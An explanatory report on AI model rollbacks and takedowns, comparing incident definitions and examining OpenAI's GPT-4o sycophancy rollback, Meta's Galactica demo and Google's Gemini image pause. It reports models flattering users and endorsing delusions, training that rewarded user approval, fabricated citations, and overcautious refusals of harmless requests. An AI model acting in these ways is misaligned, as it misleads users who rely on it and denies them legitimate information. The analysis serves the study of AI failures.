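# AI Model Rollbacks, Pulled Releases and Paused Features: Incidents, Near Misses or Successful Interventions?

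## AI withdrawals and the terms used to classify them

AI companies sometimes withdraw a model or feature after release because of a problem that emerged in use. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. In February 2024 Google switched off its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after some of the images turned out inaccurate or offensive. In November 2022 Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work, three days after launch, when users had shown that it wrote convincing falsehoods and racist remarks.

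People who keep records of AI failures have several terms for classifying a withdrawal, and they disagree about what the terms mean. Their choice of definition affects tallies of AI incidents, because all three cases could count under one definition, while the GPT-4o case may not count under another.

### Kinds of withdrawal

A withdrawal is when a developer removes or reduces access to a released AI model or feature because of a problem with it. Retiring an old model to replace it with a better one does not count, and neither does holding a model back before release.

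Withdrawals take four main forms. In a rollback, the developer replaces a released version of a model with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Users keep the product and may notice only that it behaves differently. A takedown ends public access to a model or demo. In a pause, the developer switches off one feature and says it intends to bring it back. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had "temporarily paused" images of people while it worked on a better version. A restriction leaves the feature running but limits who can use it, how much, or for what purposes.

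The term a company uses for a withdrawal is not always accurate. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduced the announcement about Galactica, which included the words "paused the demo for now". But the public lost access to the whole demo, which makes it a takedown. Researchers who wanted to study the models could still get them, according to the same announcement, so the decision combined a takedown of the demo with something closer to a restriction on the models.

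### Why a developer can take a model back

The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini run on computers their developers control, not on users' devices. Software on those computers sends each message to whichever version of the model the developer has put into service. If the developer changes that version, everyone's next message goes to a different model, without users having to install or return anything. The developer can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's message, to change the model's behavior without retraining it. And it can switch off a feature, so that the app stops passing on certain kinds of request.

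OpenAI used two of these levers in turn. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to soften the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The Sunday edit left the faulty version in service with new instructions, so it was not a withdrawal. Outsiders would have had little chance of identifying the edit if OpenAI had not described it, and a developer that stopped at that step might leave no public trace of a problem.

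A developer has this kind of control only while it alone runs the model. Closing a website does not stop people who have their own copies from using them. When Meta disabled the Galactica demo, it removed the easiest way to use the model, but The Conversation reported that the code was still available for anyone to use.

### Three sets of definitions

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew them up for the OECD after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm:

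- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and so to any of the same harms. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, as hazards.

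In their notes on the definition, Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health. They place misinformation, hate speech and damage to a person's reputation under rights, and damage to an organisation's reputation under harm to property. By a literal reading, a chatbot has caused an AI incident if it does enough damage to its own developer's reputation. This complicates the study of withdrawals, because companies often withdraw products amid bad publicity, and on this reading the publicity alone could turn a withdrawal into an incident.

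The OECD has kept the wording of both definitions since 2024. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats them with no change of substance. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the methodology page for an OECD monitor that collects AI incidents from the news, still gave the 2024 text in early December 2026.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive in which editors attach news reports and other documents to numbered incidents, defines an incident differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines it as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record public claims without ruling on whether each one is true. Harm that has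 not yet happened or been detected is an "issue", which the database records separately. For example, the database classed research showing that small changes to a stop sign could fool image-recognition software as an issue because nobody had exploited the weakness.

"Near harm" has a narrower meaning in the database than in ordinary speech. Atherton and McGregor require a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system that stopped it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. A rollback could be classified either way. OpenAI's staff are not part of GPT-4o, so they resemble the worker who cuts the power, but a company that monitors its own product after release and pulls it when something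 looks wrong could also describe that as a safeguard working as designed.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out a sequence of four stages. A hazard is a condition of the system, and a situation arises when a system with that condition comes into contact with the outside world. A near miss is an event that could then have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues", and near misses and harm events "incidents". In the GPT-4o case, the hazard existed once OpenAI had trained the update, and the situation began when OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before the general release. After that, any conversation in which a user took the model's flattery seriously might have been a near miss or a harm event, depending on what the user did next. Wei and Heim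 present this as a working definition and note that no consensus had emerged by July 2025.

The word "hazard" therefore has two meanings. The OECD can use it for an event, including a close call with real users, while Wei and Heim use it only for the underlying condition, which can exist before anyone has used the product.

| Definition | Harm happened | Harm nearly happened | A weakness, but no event yet |
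|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and Aranda, for the OECD | Incident | Hazard | Hazard |
| Atherton and McGregor, for the AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident | Issue |
| Wei and Heim | Incident (harm event) | Incident (near miss) | Issue (hazard or situation) |

### One withdrawal, several labels

The three schemes classify a case the same way when the harm is plain. In October 2025 Google removed its model Gemma from AI Studio, a platform for software developers, after the model generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against US Senator Marsha Blackburn, according to the OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025). The case is an incident under each definition because it has an identifiable victim and a recognised type of harm.

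The GPT-4o rollback is harder to classify. OpenAI's account of it said that the model's behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct, but did not describe any particular user who had been harmed. On that evidence alone, the case is a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Under Wei and Heim's, it is an incident if at least one conversation came close to causing harm. The AI Incident Database would class it as an incident if someone could document that this had happened, and otherwise as an issue. If a user came forward a year later with good evidence of having been hurt, the OECD label would change from hazard to incident, although nothing about the model or the rollback had changed.

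Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same split across the field. Most definitions written for policy, including those from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, are based on harm that has happened, while several broader ones also include harm that could have happened. They list as an unsolved problem whether to count unrealised harm and where to draw the line between a near miss and an incident.

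In practice, the labels are less clear-cut than the definitions. At the OECD's monitor, an event's label depends partly on how journalists wrote about it. According to the OECD, a language model first classifies a summary of the event and then each news article about it. If the two disagree, the event gets the most common label among the articles. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards.

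The monitor's output on the older cases supports this. The OECD's *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022) classes Galactica as an incident on the grounds that inaccurate and biased scientific text had already harmed communities. The monitor was less consistent on Gemini. According to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Faces Backlash Over Political and Racial Bias* (2024), the outputs "have directly caused harm". Another entry from the same week, the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Ideological Bias and Misinformation in Content Moderation* (2024), classes an article about Gemini's biased answers as a hazard because "no concrete harm is reported". The second entry is not about the image pause, but it covers a similar complaint about the same product. The OECD does not treat these machine-made labels as its official view, so they are better evidence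 that its definition is very open to interpretation than of how it ought to apply.

Human editors of incident records also have difficulty deciding who was harmed. For Galactica, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 399* lists Meta, which built the model, as an allegedly harmed party, along with Facebook and minority groups. An older set of labels in the database sorted incidents by whether harm had occurred, with 41 labelled "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 "unclear/unknown". If that is typical, it will often be impossible to classify incidents with confidence by whether harm occurred.

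### Fault, outcome and response

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for the fault in the model, the outcome for users and others affected, and the developer's response. In GPT-4o's case, the fault was a tendency to flatter, and the developer responded by editing the prompt and then rolling back the model.

A fault in a model does not always cause harm. For example, a chatbot may give a wrong answer that nobody relies on. Harm can also occur when a model does what its makers built it to do. In July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth and withdrew it after people used it, within a day, to make false pictures of real places, according to the OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026). The generator produced the pictures that users asked for, and the weakness, if there was one, was Google's decision to offer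 it there with too few safeguards. A company may withdraw a product because it has found real danger or because the headlines are bad, and outsiders cannot tell which from the withdrawal alone.

Existing record-keeping already separates the AI model's role, the harm and the response to some extent. Perset and colleagues' reporting form has one field for whether the incident is linked to the AI model, others for the type and severity of harm, and another for action taken, with options such as mitigation and ceasing. Of these, only the harm fields are compulsory, so a valid report could leave the other two blank. Atherton and McGregor class disabling a feature or updating a model as an "incident response", which editors attach to the record of the original event. They also warn that calling a system "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect.

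Four views of withdrawals compete, and each starts from a different part of this picture:

- On the incident view, a withdrawal marks an event in which an AI system had already done harm by the time the developer acted.
- On the hazard or near-miss view, the system could have done harm, but nobody has shown that it did.
- On the intervention view, a withdrawal is a success, because the developer noticed a danger after release and cut it short.
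- On the recall view, which borrows from product safety law, a withdrawal is the correction or removal of a defective product, whether or not the defect has hurt anyone.

Only the incident and hazard views directly contradict each other, and only under definitions like the OECD's, which classify events by whether harm occurred. The intervention view concerns the response and the recall view concerns the fault, so either could be true whether or not harm occurred. For example, the GPT-4o update might have been a defective product that OpenAI recalled quickly, after it had done some harm that nobody recorded.

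## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the rollback. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was a short statement on 29 April 2025. The second, on 2 May, explained how the company had trained and tested the update and why it had gone ahead with the launch. The New York Times later covered the same events in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The accounts agree on the main dates but differ on how plainly staff had warned about the update before launch and how well the version that replaced it behaved.

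### Timeline and exposure

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality" (Neowin, 2025). OpenAI published no proper list of changes, but according to The Decoder (2025), it said the new version would save memories differently, do better at science and mathematics, and steer conversations more actively towards "productive results".

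Users began complaining almost at once. VentureBeat (2025) described one user who proposed a joke business selling excrement on a stick. The model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was not good enough. It edited the system prompt late that night and rolled the model back over Monday 28 and Tuesday 29 April.

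Going by these dates, people who got the faulty version in the release had it for between a little over two days and about five. The shortest period assumes they got it late on Friday and lost it early on Monday, and the longest runs from the start of the release to the end of the rollback. The version was generally available with its original system prompt for between two and four days, until the Sunday edit. The small group who tried the update before launch had it earlier, for a period OpenAI did not specify.

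The number of people exposed to the update is harder to estimate. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users, but this is only an upper bound. The update was in general service for less than a week, and some of those users would not have opened ChatGPT in that time or would have chosen a different model. The figure also doesn't show what people used the model for, and flattery matters much less to someone who wants a pasta recipe than to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

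### How the training went wrong

Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a very large body of text. According to OpenAI, post-training has two steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and a set of reward signals scores them. The training process then adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

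OpenAI uses several reward signals together and gives each a weight. They cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward for a response is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w is that signal's weight. OpenAI did not publish its weights or formula, but this simple version is enough to show the problem.

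The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked a response, and people often like agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" to appear better than they are. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

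An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The result depends on how much of the total weight goes to user approval:

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
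| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once approval has more than a third of the weight. Suppose two teams each make a different change that gives approval 20% of the weight. Each team, testing its own change alone, sees the honest answer still score higher. With both changes in the same model, approval has 40% of the weight, so the flattering answer scores higher and each round of training makes flattery more likely.

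OpenAI's process was vulnerable to this kind of failure. It tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model for launch. The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Memory could also have increased sycophancy, though it is not a reward signal. OpenAI had seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

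How much each change contributed is still unclear. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise reported that its teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its second account, OpenAI blamed the combination of changes and called this an "early assessment". All three explanations include user approval, so its role is fairly well established. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because they would have to retrain the model with and without each change.

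### The checks before launch

OpenAI described four kinds of check that a model goes through before release.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| "Vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
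| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI gave no specific result |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "hadn't run the right tests". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

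OpenAI's safety evaluations were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. They mostly tested whether the model refused dangerous requests, but a sycophantic model can cause harm by agreeing with a user who has no harmful intent. OpenAI also measured some kinds of model misbehaviour, including hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to block launches, so a sycophancy score used in the same way might not have stopped this release.

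OpenAI's A/B tests, which gave different versions of the model to different groups of users and compared the results, probably scored the new model higher because of its fault. One measure was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had also just added to the model's training, so a model trained to earn approval could be expected to earn it in the test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff called the winning candidate HH. Four employees told them that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

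Of the four, only the vibe checks are known to have produced a warning, and accounts differ on what it was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

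Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but nobody recorded it as a formal test finding. But in OpenAI's account, managers had only a vague unease to weigh against good numbers, while the newspaper reported that the staff best placed to judge had already identified the fault. The newspaper's version is probably closer to what happened, because it rests on several employees' recollections, which fit the testers' unease that OpenAI itself described. Either way, OpenAI knew that some of its experts had doubts and launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

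### What the rollback restored

In its first account, OpenAI wrote that users were back on an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". Later evidence suggests that this version was also sycophantic, though less blatantly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified the version OpenAI restored as GG, released in late March 2025. GG was one of "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic, in a post also covered by Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had also begun receiving odd emails in March, before the withdrawn update, HH, existed, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

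OpenAI did not name the restored version in either of its two accounts, but both are consistent with its being GG. OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the "previous" version, and Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, recorded an update in late March. Willison also noted that the March version had reached second place on the LM Arena leaderboard, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. That rank shows that people liked its responses, as the A/B tests had shown for HH.

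Besides restoring the old version, OpenAI adjusted the system prompt "for the model that remained in production", according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety document for the next main model. OpenAI acknowledged there that system prompts have less effect than further training. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that fully addressing sycophancy would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

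Research on other assistants also shows that instructions affect how often an assistant validates users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), assistants told to be sycophantic validated the user in about 94% of responses to a set of social questions, and even an assistant told to be objective did so in about 50%.

No published independent test compares the restored version directly with HH. Neowin noted on launch day that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not through the API, which lets developers send a model large numbers of test questions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Researchers cannot easily test the restored version now either, because the last GPT-4o version that OpenAI preserved under a fixed date is from November 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

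The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The Decoder reported that while HH was in service, a user asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and it replied that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize". After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked whether it thought she was a god, and it answered that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". The second reply is more sensible, but one answer to a different question is very weak evidence that the rollback fixed the problem.

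Later tests show that GPT-4o remained more sycophantic than its successor, GPT-5. In OpenAI's August 2025 evaluation, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had another language model play a user in 14 scenarios, including vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns per conversation, then graded every response. GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 per turn on a severity-weighted count of sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o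 offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake company denial. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

The study was small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, although OpenAI's documentation presents the two as closely matched. Researchers who test only through the API may therefore misjudge what ordinary users see. Because OpenAI could have changed GPT-4o again between April and the autumn, neither comparison with GPT-5 is strictly a test of GG.

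GPT-4o was not an outlier for sycophancy among the models on the market. According to The Decoder, it did better than Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on Spiral-Bench, a test of how far models encourage delusions, though the test's creator still called GPT-4o a "glazer", slang for a flatterer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found high rates of social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of a user's self-image, across the 11 models they tested. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that 73.5% of 102 other models were less sycophantic than a baseline that averaged GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but this average does not show where GPT-4o alone would rank.

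Any such ranking also depends on the test's definition of sycophancy. *Syco-bench*, a set of four tests by the developer Tim Duffy, measures whether a model sides with the user in an argument, mirrors the user's opinions, favors the user's ideas and plays along with delusions. Models' scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so a model that stopped praising users excessively could still play along with their delusions.

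These findings complicate the exposure figures, because the length of the event depends on which fault is recorded. If the fault was the extreme flattery of HH, most users had it for two to five days. If it was a more general sycophancy, it began no later than March, the rollback only reduced it, and it probably lasted in ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced that model in August.

### Promises and follow-through

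OpenAI promised a long list of changes in its two accounts, and there is public evidence that it kept several of them.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and three months later it published results from one alongside GPT-5. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training. This addresses the cause more directly than a prompt edit, but it could repeat the weakness of the April A/B tests. If the launch test scores responses in much the same way as the training did, a good result is less informative. The independent comparison by Kirgis and colleagues is some reassurance that the improvement was real.

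OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that emotional reliance, only a research topic in May 2025, had its own evaluation by October. OpenAI had also promised a choice of default personalities, and by November users could pick from options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

OpenAI admitted that it had communicated badly in April and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations. By 2026 it was announcing small changes in tone. Its release notes for 22 January describe a system prompt edit that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and those for 10 February describe another adjustment to the model's style.

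It is less certain that OpenAI announces every such change. Kirgis and colleagues compared tests of GPT-5 through the same API endpoint in August and October 2025. In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. They cited this as an example of why researchers need to know about updates. A new version of ChatGPT's default model may explain the change. OpenAI released it on 3 October and later published test results for it. But a researcher who knew only the endpoint's name could not have told that the model behind it was different.

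OpenAI's most important promise was to let behaviour problems block a launch, even on testers' judgement alone and even when A/B tests look good. Doing so would have stopped HH. This promise is also the hardest to verify, because the public usually doesn't learn about updates that OpenAI holds back. OpenAI promised an opt-in "alpha" test only "in some cases", so it is hard to say what would break that promise.

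OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which may be a better target but is harder to measure than a click, and it did not promise to stop training on user ratings. The commercial pressure to please users continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned all staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return visits were among the results that had favored HH in April.

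## The Galactica takedown and the Gemini image pause

The GPT-4o rollback undid an update to a product people already relied on, while in the two earlier cases Meta and Google withdrew something they had just launched. Meta closed its Galactica demo after about two days, and after three weeks Google paused Gemini's ability to make images of people. Both acted after users posted bad results online.

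### What Meta built and promised

Meta meant Galactica to help scientists cope with the volume of new research. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) proposed that a language model could replace search engines as the usual way to access the scientific literature. They argued that a search engine only points to documents, while a model trained on those documents could connect and summarise their contents. They trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. About 48 million scientific papers supplied 83% of these, and most of the rest came from code, reference works and databases.

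This approach made false references likely. The team put special markers around every citation in the training text so that the model would learn to predict which paper a passage should cite. Galactica did not look the paper up, so it could produce a reference that suited the passage but did not exist. Its prose could also contain made-up facts. Andrew Ng explained in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022) that training rewards a language model for producing likely text, which it can do while making up facts.

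Taylor and colleagues knew about the problem. They called a way of verifying the model's output "critical for production applications" and left it to future work. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, their largest model scored 26%. That was higher than the 21% scored by OPT, an earlier Meta model, but they acknowledged it was still low.

The publicity on 15 November 2022 was less cautious. Papers with Code, the Meta team that developed Galactica, posted that it could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and write scientific code. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further the same day, promising that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, 2022, a post on a Columbia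 University blog).

### What users found

Scientists tried the demo on subjects they knew. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*. Some answers credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article by academics in The Conversation, reports that the model used the right vocabulary when asked about their fields but confused related algorithms. The article argues that a tool is no use for explaining a subject to non-experts if only an expert can catch its mistakes.

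Other users tried to get Galactica to produce harmful text. Greene (2022), in *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, described getting a wiki entry on the benefits of suicide and research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, which Galactica recommended as a source of "dietary silicon". It also gave him incorrect instructions for making napalm.

The demo also blocked some legitimate queries. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Vice attributed this to automated filters. AIDS is a large field of medical research, so this was a serious gap in a tool for scientists.

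Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. It had opened on the Tuesday, so it ran for about two days, though the press usually reports three. In its announcement, Meta thanked users for their feedback but did not mention what was wrong.

### What stayed available

Meta closed the demo without restricting access to the models. Anyone could download the weights, which the launch post had linked to. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are all that someone with suitable hardware and software needs to run it. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* wrongly took Meta's announcement, which had offered the models to researchers, to mean that researchers had to ask for them.

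A second way to try Galactica in a web browser closed the next day. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, had a built-in testing tool on its page for the largest version. The page's change log (Hugging Face, 2022) shows that an employee, Omar Sanseviero, disabled the tool on 18 November, but the model's weights remained available for download.

They were still there in July 2026, when Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the information page for that version, showed 701 downloads in the previous month. The page gives a non-commercial licence and includes a warning against using the model in products without safeguards. In 2026, PyPI, the main index of Python software, also still offered the package for running Galactica. Scientists used the model after the takedown. For example, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Extraction of Molecular Interactions and Pathway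 Knowledge*, tried using it to extract information about protein interactions.

The takedown therefore did more to protect casual users, who might have trusted the demo, than to stop anyone planning to flood journals with invented papers.

### The dispute over Galactica

Critics saw Galactica as a source of convincing false science. Black warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes", and The Conversation warned that mass-produced papers would overwhelm peer reviewers already short of time.

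LeCun answered that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he compared it to a driving assistant, a convenience that does not replace the driver's own thinking. Ng reported that LeCun pointed out that the misuse people feared from language models had largely not happened. When the demo closed, LeCun wrote: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

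LeCun replied that Greene had evidently not read the paper's section on toxicity and bias. That section does show that Galactica was less biased than comparable models on several tests. On one measure of stereotyping, where an unbiased model would score 50%, it scored 60.5%, against 67.2% for a version of GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT. But these tests mostly measured what the model wrote or rated as more likely by default. Greene had complained that it would produce arguments for almost anything on request, and Black that it got the science wrong.

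Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, conceded more a year later, in comments that Willison (2023) reproduced. Galactica had a team of eight, about a tenth the size of other language model teams at the time. Taylor wrote that the team was overworked and "lost situational awareness" when it launched a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has not yet had post-training. The team had wanted to see what scientists would ask, partly to gather material for that training. Taylor complained that journalists had instead tested the model outside its field, but added that "we should have known better".

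His phrase "without checks" probably means that nobody had thoroughly tested how the model would behave with the public. It cannot mean that there were no safeguards, because the demo had a filter and the team had run the bias tests.

Taylor also said the demo carried four disclaimers about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. This supports the defence that Galactica was a labelled research demo. Sanseviero, in *Thread by @osanseviero* (2022), praised Meta for releasing the model openly but wanted clearer disclaimers, a way to report bad output and a design that looked less like a real paper. He also objected that the publicity confused research with a finished product. The critics have the stronger case on this point, because LeCun had promised "relevant references", which the model could not reliably supply.

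Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company took the model down "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect and should have published a guide to responsible use. She also called the release "low-key", which is hard to reconcile with the launch posts.

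Two weeks after the takedown, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up. OpenAI warned users about this but, unlike Meta, left its service running, and a year later ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. Ng thought that distrust of Meta had made the reaction to Galactica harsher, and noted that Stability AI had met little criticism after releasing an image generator with few safeguards. He would have preferred a limited trial before the Galactica demo, but he praised Meta for withdrawing it quickly.

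The reports of Galactica's false and harmful text came from people testing it, and they do not identify anyone who believed the text and was harmed as a result. The filter affected users more directly by denying them information on certain subjects. Sanseviero argued that the filter further marginalised minorities. This may be why the AI Incident Database lists minority groups among those allegedly harmed, since its summary mentions the blocked queries as well as the bad science.

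### Gemini's three weeks of images

Google introduced image generation in its chatbot, then still called Bard, on 1 February 2024, according to the company's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). Google's *Bard’s latest updates* announced that the feature was free and worked in English in most countries, so its potential audience was far larger than that of a demo for scientists.

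Complaints spread widely only in the third week. DailyAI (2024) reproduced a post from 20 February about Gemini's pictures of the American Founding Fathers, and Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, described many similar posts on 21 February. Users had received images of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Gemini also often refused to make images of white people. On Thursday 22 February, Google announced it would pause images of people and release an improved version "soon".

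During the pause, Gemini could still generate images of other things and answer questions in text, but users were also complaining about its text answers. In one widely shared answer, Gemini responded that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Within days, it was answering the same question by describing Stalin's responsibility for millions of deaths. Google seems to have corrected that fault while the chatbot stayed in service, so the correction, like OpenAI's prompt edit, was not a withdrawal.

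### The two causes Google gave

Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the day after the pause that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, including violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. Image generators often show little variety unless their developers intervene, because many training datasets contain mostly white people or repeat stereotypes such as the male doctor.

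The first cause was that Google's tuning of Gemini to vary the people it showed "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", where the prompt had already determined who they should be. A request for football players leaves ethnicity open, but "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies it, and the Founding Fathers were historical people whose ethnicity is known.

The second cause was excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that "over time" the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and had refused some harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. This would explain why Gemini often refused requests for images of white people. Together, the two causes could make Gemini add diversity where it was wrong and refuse more specific requests.

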